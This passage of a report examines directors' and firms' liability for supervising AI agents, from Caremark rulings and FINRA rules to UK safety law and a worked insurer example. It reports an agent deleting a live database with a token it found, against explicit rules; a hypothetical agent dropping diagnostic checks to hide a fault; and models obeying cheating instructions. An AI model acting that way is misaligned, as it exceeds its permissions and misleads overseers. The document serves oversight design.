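The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Attendance was optional at the board's initial call about the first crash, and the board's next meetings dealt with production and profitability. No board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety until April 2019, after the second crash. The court let the main claim proceed, and Boeing's shareholders later settled it for $237.5 million and governance reforms.

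Shareholders sued Boeing's directors again after a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Workers had not put back four bolts, and a government audit then alleged 97 instances of noncompliance at the company and a supplier. This time Justice Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the claim. The board now discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders listed 95 pages of alleged red flags, or signs of possible wrongdoing, but took them from the routine reports that the board had received. Zurn held that a red flag must be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, because under a looser standard directors who asked for thorough reports would be creating evidence against themselves.

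The two rulings show that the test demands little of a board that is trying. Even gross negligence is not enough for liability. This is partly because Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, which leaves disloyalty as the main ground for suing them. *Caremark* sets only a minimum for the UK defence. A board that never asked about its AI agents would struggle to persuade a jury that the company's procedures were reasonable, but a company whose board reviewed its agents every month could still have inadequate procedures lower down. Boeing's directors were paying attention to safety, and workers still closed the door plug without an inspection or a record that they had removed the bolts.

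Whether an AI sales agent is mission critical would depend on the business. If the example insurer sells most of its policies through the agent, telling customers the truth about cover is arguably as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. A board following *Marchand* would give a committee responsibility for the agent, set regular dates for reviewing its errors, and require managers to report serious ones. Delaware courts also give boards more latitude over business risks, such as an agent selling too few policies, than over legal risks, such as an agent misleading customers.

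Directors face a greater risk of liability when they know about illegal conduct and let it continue. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden) contrasts the 2026 ruling with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank, in which the court let a claim proceed that directors had taken a year and a half to end illegal overdraft practices while they planned how to replace the revenue. The shareholder who sued wants the directors to repay the $191 million that the bank paid to settle with its regulator, according to *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). An insurer's board would be in a similar position if it knew its AI agent was misdescribing flood cover and waited until after the busiest sales season to correct it.

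A January 2023 ruling established that the duty also covers senior managers, in a case where shareholders accused the head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring red flags about sexual harassment (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*). The court dismissed the claims against the directors on 1 March 2023, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit* (2023), and separately dismissed the claim against the manager because the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue. For AI agents, the January ruling could put the duty on the executive in charge of them as well as on the board.

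As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a *Caremark* claim about failure to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have begun to bring related claims in federal courts outside Delaware. One sued Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former directors and officers in April 2026 (The D&O Diary, *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit*, 2026). Another sued 14 of Microsoft's directors and officers in June (The D&O Diary, *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure*, 2026). Both shareholders accuse the defendants of knowingly letting the company infringe copyright to develop AI. The suits concern people's decisions about training data, so even a ruling for the shareholders would give little guidance on supervising an AI agent.

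Pierluigi Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the bad-faith standard to stay the same but the evidence to change. He focuses mainly on companies that use AI to *monitor* risks. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received, but they can ignore signs that the monitoring system is failing. His examples are a fall in the number of alerts and a mismatch between the system's reports and what regulators or whistleblowers say. If the example insurer's automated monitor flagged nothing in a month when 15 customers complained about flood cover, the lack of alerts would itself be a red flag.

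### American brokers must supervise reasonably

US securities law is closer to the UK defence because its test is whether supervision was reasonable. Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act 1934 covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. It allows the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sanction a firm that did not reasonably supervise someone who then broke securities law. The SEC must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, but it does not have to prove bad faith or an intention to break the law. Penalties range from a formal censure to the loss of the firm's registration.

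The section includes a safe harbour with two conditions. The firm must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that it could reasonably expect to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. The supervisor must also have reasonably carried out the duties those procedures imposed, without reasonable cause to believe that people were not following the procedures. An insurance manager who knew that reviewers were approving an agent's messages without reading them could not satisfy the second condition of a rule like this by producing the written review policy.

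The SEC's case over Salomon Brothers shows what it expects once a red flag appears. In 1991 three senior executives, including the chairman, John Gutfreund, learned that the head of the government bond desk had submitted a false bid at a US Treasury auction. They agreed that the firm should tell the authorities, but for months nobody did. Nobody properly investigated the trader or restricted what he could do, and he broke the rules again. The SEC sanctioned all three in 1992. Each had left the matter to someone else. The same could easily happen with an AI agent if the sales, compliance and technology departments each assumed that another would pause it.

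Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Exchange Act has the same gap for AI agents as the UK fraud offence. It covers failure to supervise another *person* who commits a violation, and the Act defines a person as an individual, company or government body. When the SEC punished Knight Capital over runaway trading software, it used a separate rule on market access.

Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, avoids part of this difficulty. It requires every member firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. It also requires written procedures, named supervisors and regular reviews. A firm can breach the rule without any underlying violation, so FINRA would not have to show that an AI agent had committed one. The rule still refers to supervising associated persons,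 but FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) states that its rules are meant to be technologically neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI.

The report's new section on generative AI includes a page on agents. FINRA warns that an agent may act without human approval, exceed the authority its user intended, or take so many steps that nobody can easily trace how it reached a result. A general-purpose agent may also lack the specialist knowledge for a task, and a badly designed reward could lead it to pursue results that harm investors. FINRA suggests that firms may need supervisory processes specific to the agent's type and scope, and that they should consider how to monitor its access to systems and data, where to require human oversight, how to track its actions, and how to restrict what it can do.

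FINRA says only that firms "may wish to consider" these controls. It does not say which actions need approval or how much of an agent's work a person should read. But FINRA requires supervision to be reasonable and has named these controls, so a firm that had considered none of them would find it harder to call its supervision reasonable. A UK prosecutor could make a similar argument, although FINRA's views have no formal weight in Britain.

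FINRA's findings on market manipulation show more clearly how reasonable-looking systems fail. Some firms had surveillance software but set its thresholds too high or too low to identify meaningful activity. Others failed to reconsider the thresholds when their business changed, reviewed alerts late, gave reviewers too little training, or kept no record of what the reviews found. Some ignored outside warnings, such as questions from regulators. An insurer could make all of these mistakes with software that checks its sales agent's conversations.

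### What US prosecutors and sentencing judges ask

A good compliance programme is not a general defence for a US company. Under *respondeat superior*, the company can be guilty because of one employee's crime, however hard it tried to prevent it. The programme does matter when prosecutors decide whether to charge the company and on what terms to settle, and when a judge sets the fine.

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* sets out how its prosecutors should assess a programme. According to the Serious Fraud Office's summary, prosecutors ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. A company whose programme looks good on paper can still fail the third test, as TD Bank did when its automated monitoring missed most of its transactions.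 The guidance gives companies no rights and sets no burden of proof, but in practice a company has to persuade the prosecutor.

In September 2024 the Department added questions about AI. Prosecutors now ask how a company assesses how AI affects its ability to obey the law, and whether it manages AI risks as part of its wider risk management. They also ask what controls ensure that the company uses AI only for its intended purposes, who is accountable for it, and how the company trains staff to use it. The questions cover AI in both the company's ordinary business and its compliance department. The Serious Fraud Office was still citing this version in November 2025.

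Two of the prosecutors' new questions suit AI agents particularly well. The first is what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess its AI. The example insurer could answer by measuring how often its human sales staff make false statements about cover. If they did so in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, and the agent did so much less often by the same measure, the insurer would have a serious argument that the agent had reduced the risk. The second is how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. The agent's average error rate would not answer this, because it does not show how long each fault lasted.

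The US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges use, define an effective compliance programme more formally. The company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and promote a culture of ethical conduct and compliance with the law. At a minimum, it needs written standards, oversight by its board and senior managers, care in choosing whom to give authority, training, monitoring and a way to report concerns, consistent incentives and discipline, and a proper response when it discovers a crime. It must also assess its risks periodically. Under the Guidelines, a failure to prevent the offence does not necessarily mean that the programme was ineffective, a distinction the Italian court also drew in the Impregilo case.

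An effective programme takes three points off a company's culpability score, which normally starts at five. The fine range is one to two times the base fine at five points and 0.4 to 0.8 times at two points. For a base fine of $10 million, the credit would reduce the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. A company can lose the credit if a senior manager took part in the crime or if the company unreasonably delayed reporting it.

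Hardly any company receives this credit. In a 2022 review of thirty years of data, the US Sentencing Commission found that 11 of 4,946 convicted organisations had earned the reduction for an effective programme. Almost nine in ten of the organisations had no compliance programme.

The figure shows that effective programmes are rare among convicted companies, but it does not establish that judges set an impossible standard, because the sample is badly skewed. The Commission counts only organisations that a court has sentenced, and prosecutors may decline to charge a company with a good programme or offer it a deferred prosecution agreement. Most of the sentenced organisations were also small. How often effective programmes prevent crime, and how a large insurer with a serious programme would fare before a jury, cannot be inferred from it.

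### British employers must do what is reasonably practicable

Workplace safety law is the closest British model for the reverse burden, a rule that makes the defendant prove its defence. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the safety of their employees and others their business may affect. Under section 40, an employer accused of breaching this duty must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. As with the procedures defence, the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities.

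In *R v Chargot* (2008), a worker died when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and buried him in its load. The House of Lords held that the prosecution had to prove only that the employer had exposed someone to a material risk, and that an injury at work would usually be enough to show this. It rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution had to identify and prove what they had done wrong. Once the prosecution had proved the risk, the burden of proof passed to the employer. The Lords excluded trivial or fanciful risks and limited the duty to those a reasonable person would recognise and guard against.

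This is much easier to prosecute than the section 199 offence, because the prosecution does not have to find a dishonest person or prove a base offence. Slabe's proposed AI offence has a similar structure, but its defence would probably be easier to prove than the one in safety law, which is unusually strict about what is reasonable.

That view comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The owner is excused from taking a precaution only if these are *grossly* disproportionate to the risk. The owner must make this comparison before the accident and must prove the disproportion.

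Suppose again that the example insurer's agent costs customers £480,000 a year, and that requiring the agent to use approved wording about cover would prevent 90% of that loss, or £432,000. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the insurer could refuse if the measure cost £600,000 a year. Under *Edwards*, it would probably have to pay, because £600,000 is only about 1.4 times the benefit. At £10 million, or 23 times the benefit, it could probably refuse. The courts have not fixed a ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, so across a wide range of costs between those two figures, the insurer could not be sure whether it had to pay.

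The test is strict, but it does not make employers liable for every mistake. In *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998), which concerned a careless gas fitter, the Court of Appeal held that an isolated act of negligence by a junior employee did not prevent the company from proving the defence that it had done everything reasonably practicable through training, safe systems of work and supervision. In *R v HTM* (2006), two workers died when a lighting tower touched overhead power cables. The same court held that the employer could use evidence that it could not have foreseen what the workers did.

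AI agents may strain this kind of duty because the harm they cause can be hard to foresee. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation assumes people know the risks of their activities and can control them. An AI agent weakens both assumptions because it chooses its own way to reach a goal, and the developer may be the only one who knows its faults. The paper also doubts the comparison with employees, since an agent does not reason as a person does. It concludes that supervision after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage risk.

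This argument is strong for unusual failures, such as an agent that unexpectedly breaks into another company's computers. It is much weaker for routine ones, such as the false statements that the insurer could predict from its agent's error rate. An employer that knew its machines would injure 20 people a month could not call the next injury unforeseeable. Even for unusual failures, a court applying *Edwards* would ask what it would have cost to limit the agent's access in advance, and answering that does not require knowing exactly how the agent might misuse its access.

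Safety law could also apply directly to some uses of AI agents. An employer's duty to the public covers risks from the way it runs its business, so the prosecution does not need to show that a person did wrong. If a care home's agent ordered the wrong medicines, the company running the home might be in breach even if nobody knew about the error. The Act protects only health and safety, so it would not apply to false statements about flood cover.

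A court is unlikely to apply the full *Edwards* test to the fraud offence. Parliament had used "reasonably practicable" in safety law for decades but chose different words for section 199, where the test is what procedures it was reasonable to expect "in all the circumstances". Requiring disproportionate spending is also easier to justify for preventing deaths than for preventing financial losses. *Edwards* is more useful as an upper limit on what section 199 could require. An insurer that could prove it had adopted every control whose burden was not grossly disproportionate to the risk should satisfy any sensible reading of "reasonable procedures".

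### How the standards compare

The top and bottom of the ranking below are fairly clear, but the order in the middle is less certain because all three standards there depend on what is reasonable. The UK defence ranks above the US standards because a firm that fails to prove it is convicted. The broker-dealer rules rank below the prosecutors' guidance because the regulator has to prove that supervision was poor, although their detailed requirements may demand more of a firm from day to day.

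| Standard, most demanding first | Who bears the burden | Fault needed | Oversight expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace safety law | The employer, once the prosecution proves a material risk | None beyond failing to do what was reasonably practicable | Every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk |
| UK procedures defence (fraud) | The organisation, once the prosecution proves the base fraud | A dishonest associated person; none by senior management | Prevention procedures that were reasonable in all the circumstances |
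| US prosecution guidance and Sentencing Guidelines | In practice, the company seeking leniency | An employee's crime, attributed to the company | A well-designed, properly resourced programme that works in practice |
| US broker-dealer supervision | The regulator | Unreasonable supervision | Suitable procedures, a system for applying them, and a prompt response to red flags |
| Delaware directors' duty | The shareholder | Bad faith | An honest effort to get central risks reported to the board, and a response to clear red flags |

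## Assessing risk, limiting authority and naming who is responsible before deployment

Much of a procedures defence depends on decisions a firm makes before it switches an agent on. The firm has to identify its agents, work out what unlawful acts each could commit for the firm's benefit, limit what each may do, check the vendor, name a manager responsible for each agent, and record any risk it has left uncontrolled. The UK Home Office's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud* advises firms on these tasks, but it was written for human staff, and not all of it applies to AI agents.

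### Official guidance for deployers in 2026

Singapore's guidance is unusually detailed. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA asks deployers to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, build and test technical controls, and give users the information and training they need. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework's case studies, in which companies describe their own controls, show what is feasible but offer little evidence that the controls prevented harm.

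Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. The CMA warns businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), this applies even if another company designed or provided the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, but RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* describes it as a useful starting point for understanding what the regulator expects: clear disclosure, proper training and testing, continued monitoring, and refinement when issues arise. This responsibility arises under consumer law and does not satisfy section 199's requirement of a dishonest human.

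Cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. In its summary, the Centre tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control what they can access. Inside Global Tech reports that the French data protection authority has published a note on AI agents, but the note concerns personal data, not fraud.

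None of this guidance binds a criminal court, but a prosecutor could point out that UK public bodies had published the advice and the insurer had ignored it. The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would be the most awkward for the insurer, because selling insurance to the public is hard to describe as low-risk. The insurer could answer that the agencies were worried about cyber security, not mis-selling. That answer would be more convincing if the insurer had written down its reasons before launch.

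### Listing the agents and the people who direct them

A firm cannot assess agents it doesn't know it has. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which staff create more and more agents that nobody manages centrally. It recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and using one central system to issue and track identities and permissions. Agents built into purchased software are easy to miss. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines such agents to the vendor's own product by default, so they cannot act freely across MSD's other systems.

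Each entry in the inventory should cover both the agent's power, meaning what it can access and do, and its autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. These can vary separately. One agent might plan its own work but only be able to read files, while another follows a fixed script but can make payments.

Because section 199 requires a dishonest human, the insurer's inventory for fraud prevention should also list everyone who can write the agent's instructions, change its settings, see complaints about it or earn a bonus from its results. These are the associated persons best placed to commit fraud through the agent. IMDA also recommends recording whether an agent is acting independently or on behalf of a particular user. In a UK investigation, that record could help show whether there is a human suspect.

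WilmerHale would pay particular attention to AI that affects external statements, communications with investors and customers, and regulatory disclosures. The example insurer would therefore start with its sales agent. It should also look at any agent that tells customers why a claim has failed or prepares figures for a regulator, since either could mislead people to the insurer's advantage.

### Applying the fraud triangle

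Opportunity applies to AI agents better than the other two parts of the Home Office's fraud triangle, motive and rationalisation. To assess opportunity, the Home Office asks whether some people work with minimal oversight, how likely the firm is to detect a fraud, and whether the firm keeps limits on access to sensitive data up to date. For an agent, these are mostly questions about permissions, and the insurer can answer many of them by checking the agent's settings.

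The Home Office's questions about motive concern commissions, financial targets and time pressure. An agent earns no commission, but a badly chosen goal can have a similar effect. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, which would hide the fault from the scientists. Similarly, a sales agent told to persuade more visitors to buy could leave out a policy's exclusions, even though nobody told it to mislead them. For each goal, the assessor should identify the easiest dishonest way to meet it.

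Rationalisation matters mainly for the people around the agent. The Home Office lists excuses that fraudsters commonly make, such as "it was a group decision" or that the auditors should have caught the problem. "The AI wrote it" is the same kind of excuse, and WilmerHale's finance director was relying on a version of it.

The usual remedies apply less well to agents than the questions do. The Home Office recommends training, disciplinary procedures, and telling staff the outcome of fraud investigations. The nearest equivalents for an agent are instructions, testing and withdrawal of access. DeBardeleben argues that these work differently, because an employee deciding how to act knows that misconduct could damage their future. An agent has no career to protect, so changing it afterwards is an engineering repair rather than a deterrent. He concludes that an organisation's liability has to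 lead to preventive controls before the agent acts. A successful repair does, however, apply to every later conversation, whereas dismissing one salesperson may not change how the others sell.

### Why goals are riskier than rules

The way people instruct an agent can also affect their own honesty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first main study, 597 people in the US each saw ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

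Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a simple computer program report for them. One group gave the program an explicit rule for each possible roll. Another chose one of three sets of training examples (honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest). The last group set the program's goal on a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
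|---|---|
| In person, without delegating | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through a choice of training examples | About 50% |
| Through a goal | About 15% |

A second study, of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, found very similar results among those who delegated. The researchers' explanation is that people writing rules have to spell out the lie, while people setting a goal can leave the machine to work out how to cheat and can avoid feeling responsible for it.

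The 15% figure needs caution because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have scored about 14%. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Still, a dial with six dishonest positions may suggest that some dishonesty is acceptable. The most anyone could earn from the rolls was 60 cents, and nobody risked a job or a prosecution. Companies can therefore rely more on the direction of the effect than on its size.

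In a later study, 390 people wrote ordinary instructions for human and AI agents in a die task. The participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, a similar share to that under explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked AI to cheat more often than they asked humans. But in this task and a similar one about tax, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

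These models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are now old, and current agents may behave differently. This does not affect the results for rules and goals, because the participants were instructing a simple program.

For the example insurer, this mainly implies giving its sales agent specific rules where it can. A manager can set a goal such as "Sell more home insurance" without thinking about how the agent will achieve it. But a manager who wanted to mislead customers would have to replace a rule such as "Describe flood cover only in the approved wording, and state the exclusions before quoting a price" with something plainly dishonest. That might deter some managers and would leave clearer evidence against the others.

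WilmerHale cites the same research in warning that people feel most distant from a dishonest act when they give AI outcome-oriented prompts. The experiments support this more clearly for the dial than for written prompts, which led to far less cheating. A setting that let a sales manager balance accuracy against sales would be much closer to the dial, and the insurer should disable it.

A firm that replaces sales staff with an agent may also lose the unwritten safeguard of employees who refuse to mislead customers. A manager who wants 50 salespeople to hide an exclusion has to persuade them, and any of them might report it. With an agent, the manager may only have to change a sentence in its instructions. Someone outside the sales department should therefore approve changes to those instructions. DeBardeleben similarly argues that the process that proposes an agent's action should not be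 the only one to approve and audit it.

### Setting limits for the sales agent

IMDA recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. It also prefers limits enforced by the surrounding software to limits stated only in the agent's instructions. For example, an agent instructed not to open medical records may still open them unless the software denies it access.

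The experiments by Köbis and colleagues support this preference. The researchers added warnings to the AI models' instructions, including a reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. In the die task, three of the four models still usually cheated unless the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. A general instruction to "treat customers fairly" might therefore achieve little.

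Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, applies hard limits to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use particular employee records and caps the total bank transfer. Separate hardware then checks every action against that authorisation and blocks anything outside it.

Dayos, which sells business automation software, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample of these. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

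The example insurer could use the same three groups, but it would have to sort its agent's actions differently. IMDA suggests requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as sending communications. Nearly everything a sales agent does is a communication, and having people approve all 200,000 actions a month would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The insurer would have to sort messages by content instead. The limits below are illustrative.

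| Sales agent's action | Status | How the insurer enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain cover in approved wording | Free | The agent selects text from a library that only compliance staff can edit |
| Give a standard quote or send policy documents | Free | The agent can read the pricing system but cannot change it |
| Refund up to £50 | Free, up to £1,000 a day in total | The payment system rejects anything above either limit |
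| Explain cover in its own words | Needs approval | Software holds the message until a trained reviewer releases it |
| Refund £50–£500, or offer a discount above 10% | Needs approval | The payment and pricing systems wait for a manager |
| Send one message to more than 100 customers | Needs approval | Compliance staff release the message |
| Promise that a future claim will succeed | Forbidden | Software blocks likely phrases, and reviewers look for others |
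| Refund more than £500, or open medical records | Forbidden | The agent has no access |
| Change its own instructions, permissions or records | Forbidden | The agent has no access |

The daily limit on total refunds is there because an agent could issue thousands of small refunds without exceeding the limit on any single one.

Most of these limits are reliable, since a payment system can reject a £600 refund every time. The ban on promising that a claim will succeed is weaker, because an agent could phrase such a promise in many ways. IMDA accepts that safeguards using AI models may work better where fixed rules cannot define the risk, and advises adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. Approved wording will not prevent every false statement either, because the agent could send a customer an accurate paragraph about the wrong policy.

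The insurer should also estimate how much work the middle group will create. If 2% of the agent's actions needed approval, reviewers would receive 4,000 requests a month, or about 190 every working day. The insurer would then have to hire enough reviewers, expand the approved wording, or narrow what the agent does.

A gradual launch would limit the harm from mistakes in the table. When GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding agents, it began with its own employees and low-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to external tools. The insurer could begin with one simple policy and check the agent's statements about it before adding flood cover.

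### Checking the vendor

The Home Office suggests checking the trading history and regulated status of people who will act for the organisation. It also recommends contracts that require compliance and let the organisation end the arrangement after a breach. An insurer can apply these checks and contract terms to the company that supplies its AI sales agent, but it also needs to check the agent itself, because a reputable vendor can still supply an unsuitable one.

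IMDA recommends requiring vendors to disclose what an agent can do and how it handles data. It also tells deployers to look for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent, narrow access credentials, and logs of the tools it has used. If these are missing, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent a narrower task. WilmerHale advises companies to make sure their contracts give them enough information about a system's limitations and the ability to audit its content.

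The most useful questions for the example insurer would be specific, such as how often the agent misdescribed exclusions in tests on home insurance, which model it uses, whether the vendor can replace that model without notice, and whether the vendor's staff can change the agent's instructions. A vendor may refuse to answer some of these, particularly if it depends on another company's model. The insurer could still test the agent on its own policies before signing. If it bought the agent without answers or tests, it would struggle to argue that it had assessed the risk.

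### Naming a manager and recording what remains

IMDA divides responsibility for agents among senior decision makers, product teams, cyber security teams and users. This reflects how companies work, but it could reproduce the failure at Salomon Brothers, where each executive left the problem to someone else. The accounting firm PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, divides the work among several teams but makes a "use case owner" accountable for the responsible use of the system. WilmerHale also recommends an accountable senior manager for higher-risk uses.

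The insurer's accountable manager should have the authority to pause the agent without asking the sales department. The Skansen case suggests that the sales manager should not hold this role. The Home Office expects fraud prevention to continue while key staff are on leave. If the agent works at night and at weekends, the accountable manager will need a deputy with the same authority.

Some risk will still remain, and the insurer should record it with the name and position of whoever accepted it. Suppose approved wording prevented 90% of the agent's 20 false statements a month. The insurer would record that it still expected about two a month, why it had not adopted further controls, how it would find and correct the errors, and when the acceptance would expire. Without an expiry date, the insurer could keep relying on the decision long after the agent had changed.

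A manager who measured the agent's errors, paid to reduce them and arranged to correct the rest would be hard to describe as dishonest, even though a document like this could look incriminating because it shows the manager knew some of the agent's statements would be untrue.

### When to reassess the risk

The one-to-two-year review cycle that the Home Office describes is too slow for an agent whose model may change within months. Suppose an update raised the sales agent's error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 just after a review. The agent would then make 200 false statements a month, or 4,800 if nobody checked it again for two years. IMDA had to issue a new version of its own framework in May 2026, four months after the launch, and updated that version in June.

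The Home Office leaves the frequency of reviews to each organisation, so a firm can set its own triggers for an earlier one without departing from the guidance. IMDA suggests four kinds: technical changes, changes in the business or its environment, poor or unusual performance, and new regulatory requirements. For the example insurer, these could become:

- a new model, tool or permission, or a change to the agent's goals;
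- a new insurance product, or new wording in an existing policy;
- three false statements about the same subject in a month, or a total well above the expected number;
- a new bonus scheme for sales staff, or a new accountable manager;
- a relevant prosecution, settlement or piece of official guidance.

The bonus scheme is on the list because it could change a person's motive to misuse the agent, even if the agent stayed the same.

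IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to an agent's instructions, and a full reassessment for material changes, such as a new model. A lighter review is sensible for correcting a typing error, but the length of a change to the instructions is a poor guide to its importance. Replacing "help customers choose suitable cover" with "maximise completed sales" changes only a few words, but the experiments on delegation suggest that it could matter a great deal. The insurer should treat any change to the agent's goals, or to what it may say about cover, as material.

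These triggers work only if the insurer knows that something has changed. Its contract should require the vendor to give notice before replacing the model, and ideally let the insurer keep the old version while it checks the new one. If the vendor will not agree, the insurer could ask the agent the same questions about cover every week and reassess the risk if the answers change unexpectedly.

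## Keeping logs that can prove what an agent did and who supervised it

An organisation that relies on the procedures defence has to prove it, so it needs evidence of what its staff and systems did at the time. If the example insurer says that reviewers checked its sales agent's statements about flood cover but has no record of the checks, a jury may well conclude that the checks never happened. WilmerHale observes that failure-to-prevent cases often depend on what a company can prove afterwards. It advises companies to keep enough material, including prompts, drafts, significant edits and approvals, to reconstruct how AI helped to produce a statement and who approved it.

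Missing records can also hurt the prosecution, which must prove the base fraud to the criminal standard. But once it has proved the fraud, any remaining gap in the evidence counts against the insurer.

### What a useful log holds

A log is a record that software makes automatically as events happen. The Home Office's guidance does not list what a deployer should log about an AI agent, so the list below is inferred from what a court would need to find out: what the agent told the customer, what allowed it to say it, and who could have stopped it.

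- the version of the agent and of the underlying model, so that the insurer can tell whether an error began with an update;
- the agent's instructions at the time, including its goals and the approved wording available to it;
- the permissions in force, such as its refund limits and the systems it could open;
- every message it sent and every tool call (a request to other software, such as the pricing system), with the inputs and the result;
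- every approval or refusal, with the reviewer's name, the time and the information on the reviewer's screen;
- every alert, with the name of the person who dealt with it, what they did and why they closed it;
- every change to the settings, with the old and new values and the names of the people who made and authorised it.

The insurer should store the agent's exact words and the policy text it consulted. The insurer cannot rely on asking the agent the customer's question again later, because a model can answer differently each time and the vendor may have withdrawn the version the customer used. Related entries also need a shared reference number, so that an investigator can start with one complaint and find the message, the approval and the instructions behind it.

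Technical records often identify an account but not the person responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The insurer can close part of this gap by linking each permission to the manager who granted it and to the document that authorised the manager to do so.

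The history of the agent's settings could become more important if courts accepted the proposal in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) to use the way an AI system operates as evidence of the human choices behind it. The system's pursuit of a goal would stand in for intent, and its safety features would help to show the standard of care. Even under existing law, a record that a manager changed the agent's goal to "maximise completed sales" could help to show what the manager intended.

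### Ferguson's remarks on audit trails

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to describing AI agents as independent actors at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), which links to the Reuters report, recounts his explanation. Ferguson said that some companies had described systems acting beyond human control, but that later reviews of the audit trails (logs that let someone trace events in order) showed the systems carrying out instructions.

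Reuters interpreted the remarks as being about developers who instruct agents. Hennis argues that the same reasoning applies to deployers, because their staff often give an agent its task and decide what it can access.

Ferguson's description does not fit every incident. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts one from April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database and the backups. This took about nine seconds, and the platform did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion.

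The agent deleted the data without being instructed to, breaking explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. It could do this only because it had access to the token. A log of the instructions alone would have made PocketOS look careful. An investigator would also need a record of what the agent could access, which is why the list above includes both.

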